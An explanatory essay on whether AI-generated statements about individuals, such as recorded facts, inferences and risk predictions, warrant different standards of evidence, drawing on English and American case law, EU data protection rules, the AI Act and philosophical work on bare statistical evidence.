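# Recorded facts and predictions about people in AI outputs: should the standards of evidence differ?

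## What counts as a recorded fact, an inference and a prediction about a person

AI systems produce statements about individual people, and landlords, employers, lenders and officials act on them. Some of these statements report what a record holds, such as a criminal conviction. Others go beyond any record to infer what a person is probably like or predict what they will probably do. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, reported in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that banking, healthcare, taxation, insurance and marketing were making growing use of software that evaluates people in this way.

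Lawyers were asking a version of whether recorded facts and predictions about people need different evidence long before software existed. Criminal courts have long been suspicious of evidence of bad character and previous convictions. In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik treats this suspicion as part of a wider hostility to evidence about what a person tends to do.

### Three statements about Dana

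Suppose that a woman called Dana applies to rent a flat, and the landlord's AI system returns a report with three statements in it:

(a) A court register shows that Dana has a fraud conviction from 2021.

(b) Dana probably wrote a series of anonymous posts on a housing forum.

(c) Dana has a 30% chance of missing a rent payment within a year.

Statement (a) is a recorded fact: a statement that something happened or is the case, which a reader can check against a source that exists now, such as a register, document or recording. A recorded fact in this sense can be false. The system may have picked up a different Dana, or produced the sentence without consulting the register at all, but in both cases a look at the register exposes the mistake. (A mistake in the register itself is harder to catch.)

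Statement (b) is an inference, meaning a statement about a person that someone or some program draws from other data and that goes beyond what any source records. No source connects Dana to the posts. Statement (c) is a prediction, meaning an inference about what a person will do or what will happen to them, which nobody can check when it is made. The forum's account records could settle (b) if the forum released them. The landlord has to wait out the year to check (c), and even then the rent ledger will show only whether Dana paid, not whether the 30% estimate was right.

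The 30% is also a risk score if a fixed formula or model produced it. Such a score usually depends on a reference class, the group whose observed rate is used as the probability for one of its members. Dana belongs to many groups (tenants of her age, tenants in her city, tenants with a fraud conviction), and their rates of missed rent may differ a lot.

A landlord who reads "30%" may think "unreliable". That word ascribes a propensity to Dana, a tendency to behave in a certain way, which people sometimes express as a probability and sometimes as a trait. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, separate the steps in this reasoning with a hiring example. An employer with a model that forecasts how long employees stay applies the pattern to one applicant, reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence, and rejects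 the applicant. Each step needs its own grounds, because a model can forecast retention accurately without measuring diligence, and a true finding about diligence would still not settle whether to hire. Dana's case has the same steps, from a rate among other tenants to a judgment of her character to a refusal.

### Past and future, trace and predictive

The three statements can be sorted by time, with (a) and (b) about the past and (c) about the future. Evidence lawyers also sort evidence by how it relates to the event, a distinction Pundik takes from Uviller's *Evidence of Character to Prove Conduct* (1982). Trace evidence is what an event leaves behind, like a fingerprint or an eyewitness's memory. Predictive evidence is an established event or trait from which one reasons forward to its likely repetition, such as a motive, a past offence or membership of a group.

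Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, call trace evidence "diagnostic" because the crime causes it. A crime produces a fingerprint through a physical mechanism and a memory of it through a cognitive one. A defendant's earlier offences would exist whether or not the defendant committed the crime now on trial. Anderson (2025), in *Knowledge and merely predictive evidence*, gives the example of a scatterbrained roommate who always forgets to water the plants. Her habit is good reason to expect that she will forget again, but only the wilting plants are an effect of her having forgotten.

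Predictive evidence is often used to establish what has already happened. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) gives the example of using a suspect's old conviction as evidence that they committed a past burglary. Suppose that prior offenders commit 80% of burglaries in an area and make up 1% of its population. The usual measure of how strongly evidence favours guilt over innocence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. Here it is roughly 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, so the conviction appears to multiply the odds of guilt by 80. Di Bello and colleagues reject that last step. They argue that the ratio bears on whether the suspect commits burglaries at some time or other, and that nobody can apply it to this particular burglary without knowing more.

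So the two distinctions cross, and Dana's case shows how.

| | Trace evidence | Predictive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past event: Dana wrote the posts | The posts contain misspellings that Dana habitually makes | Dana has complained about landlords under her own name before |
| Future event: Dana will miss rent | None, since the event has left no traces yet | Dana missed payments at an earlier address |

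The empty cell explains why people confuse the two distinctions. Every prediction has to rest on predictive evidence, but an inference about the past may rest on either kind, and the wording of statement (b) doesn't show which kind it rests on. The same item can also be a trace of one fact and predictive evidence for another. The register entry is a trace of Dana's conviction because the conviction led the clerk to make it, but the entry is predictive evidence when someone offers it as a reason to expect missed rent.

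Bare statistical evidence, the extreme case, is a frequency in a group with nothing that links the particular person to the event. In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. A spectator picked at random is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, but few people would hold that spectator liable on the numbers alone. Di Bello and colleagues (2026) distinguish such cases from criminal profiles. Being in that crowd has only an accidental connection with not paying, whereas an earlier burglary has a plausible causal connection with a later one.

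### How data protection law sorts the same statements

Data protection specialists sort personal data by origin. The most common scheme comes from a 2014 paper by Abrams, *The Origins of Personal Data and its Implications for Governance*. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* reproduces it with examples and an estimate of how aware people are that the data exist.

| Category | Examples | Awareness |
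|---|---|---|
| Provided | Applications, card purchases, social network posts, court records | High |
| Observed | Website cookies, location sensors, faces on CCTV | Medium to low |
| Derived | Credit ratios, average purchase per visit | Medium to low |
| Inferred | Credit and fraud scores, risk of developing a disease | Low |

Dana's conviction counts as provided, although she did not volunteer it. This makes more sense if the scheme ranks data by how aware the person is of it, since Dana knows that the court has a record of her. The ratio of her rent to her salary would be derived, and anyone with the two figures can calculate it. Statements (b) and (c) are both inferred. The scheme therefore separates Dana's conviction from everything the system worked out about her, but does not distinguish a guess about her past from a forecast of her future.

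The categories already have legal effects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people take certain personal data from one service to another. The OECD notes that, on the Working Party's reading, this right covers data that people provided and data that a service observed, but not data that the service derived or inferred.

The GDPR also separately defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including analysing or predicting their reliability, economic situation or behaviour. The Article 29 Working Party uses speeding fines to show where profiling begins. A fine that follows automatically from a speed camera's evidence need not involve profiling. It becomes a decision based on profiling if the authority monitors someone's driving habits over time and bases the amount on an assessment of them, for example whether the driver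 is a repeat offender. Looking up Dana's conviction is similar to issuing the automatic fine. Scoring her chance of missing rent is profiling under any interpretation of the term. Attributing the posts to her is very probably profiling too, if the purpose is to judge what sort of tenant she would be.

Language models make it harder to sort statements by origin. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use seven states of information, including "retrieved", "generated" and "inferred". A system might retrieve statement (a) from the register or generate it from patterns in its training text, and the wording could be identical. To tell which happened, a reader needs the statement's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and how the system produced it.

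### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a claim as established. Anglo-American courts use three standards. Most civil cases require a balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call preponderance of the evidence. Some more serious civil decisions, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will, require clear and convincing evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same allegation can meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. For example, a criminal court acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him over the deaths.

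Courts seldom attach numbers to these phrases, and some judges have thought it unwise to define reasonable doubt at all. Legal probabilists, a minority among legal scholars, treat the standards as probability thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual suggestions: above 0.5 for the balance of probabilities, about 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and above 0.95 or so for proof beyond reasonable doubt. On their view, the number expresses how far the evidence justifies believing the claim. The probability of (b) can therefore lie between 0 and 1 even though Dana either wrote the posts or did not, because evidence about a settled event can be incomplete.

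Applying a threshold to statement (c) requires separating two claims. "Dana will miss a payment" has a probability of 0.3, so it meets none of the standards. The evidence for the other claim, "Dana's chance of missing a payment is 30%", might be excellent or worthless.

### Calibration

The usual way to check a claim of that second sort is to look at many of them together. A model is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them:

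P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

Here Y = 1 means that the outcome occurred. For a rent model, 30 of every 100 tenants with a score of 0.3 should miss a payment. The same check works on inferences about the past if the truth later becomes known. For example, when a system attributes posts with 80% confidence, it should name the right author for 80% of them.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between the people it scores. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants will miss a payment. A model that gives every applicant the base rate, 0.3, is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of the people with that score miss a payment. A better model gives 400 applicants a score of 0.6 and the other 600 a score of 0.1. If 240 of the 400 and 60 of the 600 miss a payment, this model is also perfectly calibrated, but it separates out a group that is six times as likely to miss a payment as the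 rest. Dana would score 0.3 on the first model and either 0.6 or 0.1 on the second. A landlord who knows only that Dana's 30% came from a calibrated model cannot tell whether it reflects anything specific to her.

### What a different standard could mean

People who call for a different standard for predictions have quite different rules in mind. There are at least six:

- A higher probability threshold. A system might have to be 95% sure, and not merely more sure than not, before it attributed the posts to Dana.
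- A required kind of evidence. Anderson argues that legal proof needs evidence causally downstream from the crime, and that without it a jury may even know that the defendant is guilty and still lack proof.
- A burden on the party asserting the claim. Mukundan and colleagues would have an institution state the exact claim it relies on, supply the evidence and explain the limits of its application.
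- A label. The report could mark (a) as an entry in a court register and (c) as an estimate from other tenants' payment histories.
- A right to contest. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a procedure for challenging unreasonable inferences, alongside a duty to justify high-risk ones in advance.
- A ban on some uses. The EU's AI Act forbids systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The GDPR, with exceptions, prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes alone, so software that rejected Dana on her score might break a rule that a letting agent who weighed the same score would not.

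A threshold or a required kind of evidence can stop a system from making a statement. A label only gives the reader information about the statement, so the system can still make one that is weakly supported. A ban on a use may apply however strong the evidence is. Someone could consistently want the same threshold for (a) and (c) and also a label on (c).

There are four positions on which of these rules, if any, predictions need. The first is that past conduct has to be proved while future conduct has to be estimated, so each needs its own standard. The second is that predictive evidence can wrong the person it concerns even when it is accurate. The third is that every statement should meet the same standard, based on how probable the statement is and how harmful a mistake would be. The fourth, most common in data protection, is that predictions need special safeguards, such as justification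 in advance and a right to challenge them.

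## The case for two standards: past conduct is proved, future conduct is estimated

English courts apply one test to the past and another to the future when they assess compensation for an injury. *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) explains the practice through two decisions of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. In one, *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), Lord Diplock said that a court deciding what happened in the past uses the balance of probabilities and treats anything more probable than not as certain. A court assessing damages must also consider what will happen, or what would have happened without the accident. It estimates the chance of those events and adjusts the award to match, whether the chance is above or below one half.

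Suppose a driver injures a cyclist, who now has a 40% chance of needing a $20,000 operation. The court awards 40% of the cost, or $8,000. Now suppose the cyclist has already had the operation, and the driver blames an old sports injury for it. If the evidence makes it 40% likely that the accident made the operation necessary, the court awards nothing for it.

| Probability | Award if the cyclist may need the operation | Award if the accident may have caused a past operation |
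|---|---|---|
| 40% | $8,000 | Nothing |
| 51% | $10,200 | $20,000 |
| 60% | $12,000 | $20,000 |

Lord Reid defended using two standards in *Davies v Taylor* (1974). A man had died in a road accident five weeks after his wife left him. She claimed for the loss of his financial support, so the court had to consider whether she would have gone back to him. The trial judge rejected her claim because a reconciliation was not more likely than not.

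Lord Reid thought this was the wrong test. He said that nobody can prove a future event will happen, and that the law does not assume otherwise. The test would also produce arbitrary awards. A widow with a 60% chance of reconciliation would receive a full award and a widow with a 40% chance would receive nothing, although Lord Reid saw little difference between 51% and 49%. The claimant still lost, because a court values a chance only if it is substantial. She had refused her husband's attempts at reconciliation and had not shown any significant chance that she would have changed her mind.

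### When a chance belongs to the past

The line between past and future is less clear than it appears in these speeches. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a schoolboy injured his hip in a fall and the hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. Even prompt treatment would have left a 75% risk of permanent disability, and the delay made the disability certain. The boy sought damages for losing the 25% chance of avoiding it, and the House of Lords rejected that claim. Lord Mackay treated the state of the hip when the boy reached hospital as a past fact. On the balance of probabilities, the fall had already caused the disability, so the delay had not deprived him of a chance of recovery.

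*Gregg v Scott* (2005) is harder to explain this way. A doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. On the trial judge's figures, his chance of surviving ten years fell from 42% to 25%. The man was still alive when the House of Lords heard his case, so his survival lay in the future. The judges still refused, by three votes to two, to compensate him for the reduced chance, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought losing a 45% prospect of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55% prospect.

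McGregor also distinguishes between causing a loss and measuring it. A claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities that the defendant caused a loss, and the court uses chances only to work out the size of the loss. In some situations the law accepts a lost chance as a loss in its own right. The claimant must then prove that the defendant took the chance away, and the court puts a value on it. The outcome can therefore depend on whether a lawyer describes the loss as a disability or as a lost chance of avoiding one. So whether an event is past or future does not alone determine which test applies, even in the area of law where the two tests are best established.

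### Past events have probabilities too

Lord Reid also said that whether a past event happened involves no question of chance or probability. Some later judges took this idea too far. In a 2013 case about the cause of a fire, Lord Justice Toulson said it is wrong to speak of a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not. The Court of Appeal repeated his view in 2018 and called percentages for past events "pseudo-mathematical".

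Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, corrected them with an example. Someone tosses two coins and hides the result. The probability that both landed heads is 25%, although they have already landed. If an observer then sees one coin and it is heads, the probability rises to 50% because the observer has new evidence, even though the coins have not changed.

Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, borrows three kinds of probability from the philosopher Hugh Mellor. Chances are features of the world, like the chance of catching a disease after exposure to it. Credences measure how strongly someone believes a claim, and can differ between people with the same evidence. Epistemic probabilities measure how far a body of evidence supports a claim. Once an event has happened or failed to happen, there is no longer any chance involved, so Toulson was right to separate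 past facts from chances. When a court finds that something probably happened, it is relying on an epistemic probability instead.

On this account, courts deal with one kind of probability when they look back and another when they look forward. The distinction fits AI outputs less neatly. "Dana probably wrote the posts" is clearly an epistemic claim. Her 30% score for missing rent resembles the probability for the hidden coins in one respect, although it looks like a chance. The score would change if the landlord's system received another document about her, even if nothing about Dana had changed.

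Leggatt doubts that courts can usually assign probabilities to past events, because they have no system for measuring how strongly the evidence supports a finding. This is a fair objection to a judge who says "55%" after hearing witnesses. It applies less to a program that attributes anonymous posts, because a calibration check can supply the measurement a judge lacks.

### Adequate evidence and chains of reasoning

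Leggatt also argues that a claim can be probable enough and still rest on evidence too thin to support a finding. In the *Popi M* case, a ship sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean. Its owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine collision improbable but had almost ruled out the insurers' theory, so he accepted the owners' explanation. The House of Lords reversed him in 1985 because he had overlooked the option of holding that the owners had not proved their case. Leggatt applies the same idea to the blue bus problem, in which the only evidence against a bus company is its share of the town's buses.

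One of Leggatt's illustrations is mistaken, however. A jar holds 100 marbles, each black or white. A sample of 20 contains 13 black marbles, and a larger sample of 70 contains 40. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, the probability that most of the marbles are black rises from a little over 90% with the smaller sample to about 98% with the larger one, because only 11 of the 30 remaining marbles now need to be black. Leggatt says that the larger sample gives firmer grounds but a lower probability, because the black share of the sample falls from 65% to 57%. In this example, at least, the probability already reflects the benefit of having more evidence.

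A different danger arises when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. In *Re D* (2014), Mr Justice Mostyn had to decide whether a mother had deliberately switched off her sick baby's oxygen in hospital. A student nurse might have turned the tap off by accident, or nobody might have touched it. The local authority's lawyer asked him to decide first whether someone had turned off the tap, and then who.

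Mostyn refused and used made-up figures to explain why. Suppose that there is a 55% probability that someone turned off the tap. If someone did, there is a 60% probability that it was the nurse and a 40% probability that it was the mother. The lawyer's method would treat the 55% as certain and then blame the nurse, who at 60% is the likelier of the two. But the probability that the nurse turned off the tap is only 60% of 55%:

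0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

The mother's figure is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the remaining 0.45 is the probability that nobody turned off the tap. That nobody did so is therefore the most likely explanation, but the lawyer's method would have ruled it out at the first step. Leggatt would rather avoid such figures in a judgment, but he accepts the point Mostyn used them to make. An AI system makes the lawyer's mistake if it stores each probable inference as a fact before drawing the next one.

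### Predictions that rest on proved facts

A court that removes a child from a family often has to consider the past and the future together. Under the Children Act 1989, a court in England and Wales may make a care order only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm as a result of poor care or because the child is beyond parental control. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), usually known as *Re J*, confirmed a rule with two steps for cases about future harm:

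1. The local authority must prove the facts behind its prediction on the balance of probabilities.
2. The court then considers whether those facts show a real possibility of harm, one that it cannot sensibly ignore given how serious the harm would be.

The prediction can therefore succeed at well under 50%, but the facts beneath it cannot.

The case concerned a woman known as JJ. Her first baby had died in 2004, aged three weeks, with fractured ribs and bruises that were not accidental. An earlier court had been unable to rule out either JJ or her partner at the time as the perpetrator. By 2011 JJ had a new partner and was helping to bring up three children, and the local authority asked for care orders. It relied only on the possibility that she had caused the baby's injuries, although it could have relied on findings that she had failed to protect the baby and had helped to hide the truth.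 That choice made the case a test of the rule.

All seven justices ruled against the authority. Lady Hale reasoned that a real possibility that something happened is not enough to predict that it will happen again. Because the test for future harm is so flexible, she thought it all the more important that the facts it relies on be firmly established. Without that requirement, parents would in effect have to prove that they had not harmed a child. Reasonable suspicion justifies an investigation and temporary protection, but not a care order, which often removes a child from the family permanently.

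The justices disagreed about whether an unproved possibility can count alongside other evidence. Lord Hope thought that JJ's status as a possible perpetrator could help to show a risk when combined with proved facts about her. Lord Wilson, with Lord Sumption's support, replied that something with no evidential value on its own adds nothing to other evidence. This argument is weak as a matter of probability, since two pieces of evidence can each be too weak alone but strong enough together. His better argument is that courts might gradually start to remove children on suspicion.

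Under the rule in *Re J*, the landlord's system could base a forecast about Dana on her fraud conviction. It could not use the anonymous posts unless the evidence showed that she had probably written them. The rule does not require the forecast probability to exceed 50%.

### Does a 51% finding throw information away?

The obvious objection is that treating a 51% finding as certain, and a 49% one as nothing, discards information. The loss can be large when a prediction depends on the finding. Suppose that parents who have injured one child have a 30% chance of injuring another, and that the figure for other parents is 2%. If it is 51% likely that a parent injured the first child, the risk to the second is:

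0.51 × 0.30 + 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.163

At 49%, the same calculation gives 0.157, almost the same result. A court that first rounds the finding up or down would instead predict 30% in the first case and 2% in the second.

There is some case for rounding when money is at stake. Suppose 100 cyclists have each had a $20,000 operation, and in each case there is a 51% probability that a driver was to blame. If the courts pay all of them in full, 49 receive $20,000 that they should not have, an error of $980,000. If the courts instead pay each cyclist $10,200, the 51 with good claims receive $9,800 too little and the other 49 receive $10,200 too much, a slightly larger total error of $999,600. However, the same arithmetic applies to operations that may happen in the future, so it is not a reason for courts to treat the past differently.

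There are better reasons for the difference. Someone did or did not injure the child, and a definite finding can have value in itself. Lady Hale noted that identifying the perpetrator helps professionals plan and work with the family, and may later help the child understand what happened. The rule also limits when the state may break up a family, which can be worthwhile even if it makes predictions less accurate. English law recovers some of the information the rule excludes. Once the authority has proved harm or a likelihood of harm, a judge deciding what is best for the child can consider that a parent may have caused a proved injury.

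These reasons apply to courts, which have to reach a decision and give the parties an answer. They don't justify an AI system deleting the 51% probability. The system can report that Dana probably wrote the posts and still use the 51% in any later calculation.

### Predictions of dangerousness in American courts

American courts have relied on a different argument for a separate standard, that some predictions are too uncertain to meet the highest one. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother asked a court to commit her son indefinitely to a mental hospital. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The US Supreme Court disagreed, but it held that a balance of probabilities was too low a standard for such a loss of liberty. It required at least clear and convincing evidence.

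Chief Justice Burger contrasted the "straightforward factual question" of whether a defendant committed a crime with the question of whether someone is mentally ill and dangerous. The second depends on how psychiatrists interpret the facts, and he doubted that a state could ever prove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is a strange reason for lowering the standard, because if nobody can reliably tell who is dangerous, one could equally conclude that the state should confine fewer people. Burger's other reasons are stronger. Commitment is not meant as punishment, doctors and relatives can correct a mistake later, and a person who needs treatment also suffers if the court wrongly refuses it.

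*Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned what evidence a jury may hear. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. He could be sentenced to death only if the jury found beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" that he would commit further violent crimes. The highest standard of proof thus applied to a claim about a probability. Two psychiatrists who had never examined Barefoot testified that he would be dangerous, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

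The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists were wrong in about two out of three long-term predictions of violence. The Court allowed the testimony anyway, and Texas executed the defendant, Barefoot, in 1984. Justice White wrote that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that cross-examination and opposing experts could expose the weaknesses. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors were likely to trust a doctor's prediction even when it was less reliable than a coin toss.

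In *Addington* the unreliability of predictions helped justify a lower standard of proof, and in *Barefoot* the court allowed predictions in a capital case despite their unreliability. A separate standard for predictions can therefore protect people less than a single standard would. English care cases avoid part of this problem by requiring firm proof of the facts on which a prediction is based, although a prediction based on well-proved facts can still be weak.

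### Facts and assessments in police files

EU law makes a similar distinction for police data. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to ensure that police and other criminal justice authorities distinguish, "as far as possible", data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. When an authority passes data on, it must also, as far as possible, include the information the recipient needs to judge whether the data are accurate, complete, reliable and up to date.

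Article 7 does not set a standard of proof for either kind of data. An officer may record a suspicion on weak grounds as long as the file distinguishes it from a fact. The wording also leaves some cases unclear, such as risk scores. A risk score goes beyond any recorded fact, but an officer might not think of it as a "personal" assessment because it comes from a formula.

There is little evidence on how authorities apply Article 7. The European Data Protection Board gathered replies from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states for the European Commission's evaluation of the Directive. One authority complained that the law gives no clear method for separating facts from assessments such as "analytical assumptions" (EDPB, 2026). It added that many police databases keep data on suspects, victims and witnesses in a single file. Sometimes the police cannot yet tell which category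 a piece of data belongs to, because that depends on evidence that emerges later. Only one authority made this complaint, but it was answering a question about investigative powers, so the silence of the others does not show that Article 7 works well elsewhere.

A duty to separate facts from assessments will have little effect if nobody checks how officers label their entries. Belgium's national police database covers nearly one in four Belgians by some estimates. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, describes it as containing both "hard facts" and hearsay. Belgium's police data watchdog regularly criticises the database for classifying facts incorrectly. *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, covers every member state and points to broader difficulties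 with understanding the Directive, complying with it and supervising the police effectively.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act goes further than a duty to label and prohibits some predictions altogether. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) applies when three conditions are met:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
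- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
- It does so solely by profiling the person or by assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the activity. This is similar to the rule in *Re J*, which also requires an established fact before anyone may use a prediction.

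Recital 42, which explains the ban, cites the presumption of innocence and says that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that cannot justify a prediction on their own. The ban does not cover Dana's rent score because missing a rent payment is not a crime.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) give examples of uses that fall inside and outside the ban. Police may not use a system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A tax authority may not select people for criminal investigation with a tool that relies only on a profile built from traits such as dual nationality and number of children. A system that predicts which parts of a city will see more crime is generally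 outside the ban, because it assesses places instead of individuals.

Because of the word "solely", a developer could try to escape the ban by adding one more input to a profile, so the guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. The phrase "objective and verifiable facts" is harder to interpret because the Act does not define it. Dana's fraud conviction is objective and verifiable, but it is directly linked to the fraud she committed in 2021, not to any fraud she might commit next year. Recital 42 refers to a reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a criminal activity, which an old conviction alone would not normally provide.

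Annex III of the Act nevertheless suggests that past offences can support a prediction. It lists, as high-risk but lawful, systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess past criminal behaviour, or to assess the risk of someone offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. A record of past crime can therefore help to make a prediction lawful, but it does not make the prediction accurate. Recidivism tools such as OxRec, which the Dutch probation service has used, can remain lawful even though their scores may still depend partly on characteristics of the kind that Recital 42 lists.

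The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but developers of recidivism tools do not yet have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to the tools from 2 August 2026, until the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

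## The case that predictive evidence can wrong a person even when it is accurate

The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from a profile applies no matter how accurate the prediction is. Such a ban is easiest to defend if accurate evidence can still wrong the person it concerns. Legal philosophers have mostly tested that idea on imaginary court cases.

Leggatt put one of the best-known cases to the audience at a legal conference in October 2023. In it, a negligently driven blue bus hits someone, and the only evidence of who operated it is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of those who voted thought this was enough to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities.

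Most scholars who have written about the case disagree with the audience that voted on it. Psychologists have also confirmed that people are reluctant to rely on bare statistics, which Ross notes is called the Wells effect. The audience was used to thinking of the civil standard as "more than 50%" and may not be typical, but its vote means that the reluctance needs to be justified.

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, discuss two similar cases, which they take from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner:

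- Red taxi. A taxi hits Jeanette at night and she cannot make out its colour. The Red Taxi company runs 75% of the taxis in town and the Green Taxi company runs the rest. Jeanette sues Red Taxi.
- Prison yard. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard, and 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one prisoner standing against the wall, but nobody can tell who it is. The state prosecutes one of the hundred.

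If standards of proof are just probability thresholds, Jeanette wins and the prisoner is convicted. The state could convict the other 99 on the same evidence, knowing that one of the hundred was innocent.

Leggatt himself finds the bus evidence too thin. He would want bus routes and timetables, for example, to see whose buses should have been on that street at the time. This objection works less well for the prison yard, where the 99% comes from a complete count of everyone in the yard and the only missing fact is which prisoner stood aside.

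### Three accounts of what is missing

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that bare statistics lack a causal connection to the claim they are used to support. In her version of the taxi case, a weaving cab makes Mrs Smith swerve into a parked car, and Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs in town. Red Cab's share of the cabs neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

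Other evidence would supply the connection. A witness might say that the cab looked red, and the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. Red Cab might have given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl. Or a drunk driver might have crashed a red cab four blocks further on, and his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Thomson's test admits the party, which is predictive evidence, so it is looser than Anderson's, which requires evidence to be an effect of the crime. Thomson's test also admits some statistics. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, a rejected applicant can use the figures as evidence, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

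Thomson thinks a causal connection matters because it provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct by luck, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. She does not think it matters because it raises the probability. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is already 0.6, and an eyewitness can be less reliable than a statistic. In another of her examples, two men independently shoot at a third, who dies from a single pellet. One of them, Tice, fired 95 of the 100 pellets. If a jury convicts Tice of murder on that figure and the pellet was his, the jury was right, but only in the way that someone who bets on the favourite and wins is right.

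The prison yard is harder for this account to explain. Each attacker helped to cause what the camera recorded, so the footage seems to have the causal connection that a market share lacks. Thomson's discussion of Mrs Smith suggests a reply. Mrs Smith's belief that she saw a cab is evidence that a cab came at her, but it isn't evidence that the cab was red, because the cab's colour made no difference to her belief. Similarly, footage of 99 indistinguishable figures would look the same whichever prisoner stood against the wall.

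In 2012, the philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher proposed a different standard, the sensitivity account, which tests whether the evidence would still exist if the claim were false. The market share fails this test because Red Taxi would still run 75% of the town's taxis if a green taxi had hit Jeanette. A reliable witness's testimony passes because the witness would not have reported a red taxi in that case.

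The prison yard case is a problem here too. If one of the attackers had stood aside and nobody else had acted differently, the camera would have shown 98 attackers instead of 99. The exact count is therefore sensitive to each attacker's guilt, but the looser statement that nearly everyone attacked is not, and whether someone goes to prison should not depend on which wording the prosecutor uses.

The philosopher Martin Smith has a more general objection to both accounts, which Schmidt and colleagues accept. If the witness honestly mistakes a green taxi for a red one, his testimony fails both tests, because no red taxi caused it and he gave it even though the claim was false. But a court has to decide whether to rely on a witness before it knows whether he is right. Enoch and his co-authors answer that the evidence has to be sensitive only when the claim is true.

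Smith's alternative is normic support. Evidence E normically supports a claim P if E being true and P false would need more explanation than both being true. If a video clearly shows a prisoner hitting the guard but he turns out to be innocent, there must be an explanation, such as an employee having tampered with the recording. If the only evidence is that 99 of 100 prisoners attacked the guard, and he turns out to be the exception, no explanation is needed, because one of them had to be. The same is true if Jeanette's taxi turns out to have been green.

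Of the three accounts, this one handles the two cases most easily. But it implies that a witness who is wrong one time in five can give a kind of support that a figure wrong one time in a hundred cannot. Defenders of statistical evidence regard this as a reason to reject the whole distinction.

Pundik objects to all attempts to find a fault in the reasoning itself. If inferring something about a person from a group's rate is bad reasoning, it should be just as bad when used for prediction, yet people accept it there. He thinks the explanation must lie in what courts use the evidence for.

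### Does blame require unpredictable choices?

A criminal trial decides whether someone deserves blame, and Pundik holds that people deserve blame only for what they do freely. He imagines Stephen, who has blotches on his skin from exposure to radiation. The radiation gives 80% of those exposed to it an irresistible urge to attack others. A prosecutor offers the blotches as evidence that Stephen committed an assault. If the radiation caused the assault, Stephen was not free and does not deserve blame. If it did not, the blotches are not evidence that he committed it.

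Pundik applies this reasoning to a prosecutor who uses the high rate of gun crime in a neighbourhood against a resident. The rate is useful evidence only if something about the neighbourhood causes people to commit gun crimes, and the resident does not control that cause. A victim's blood on a defendant's clothes raises no such problem, because the defendant's action caused the stain.

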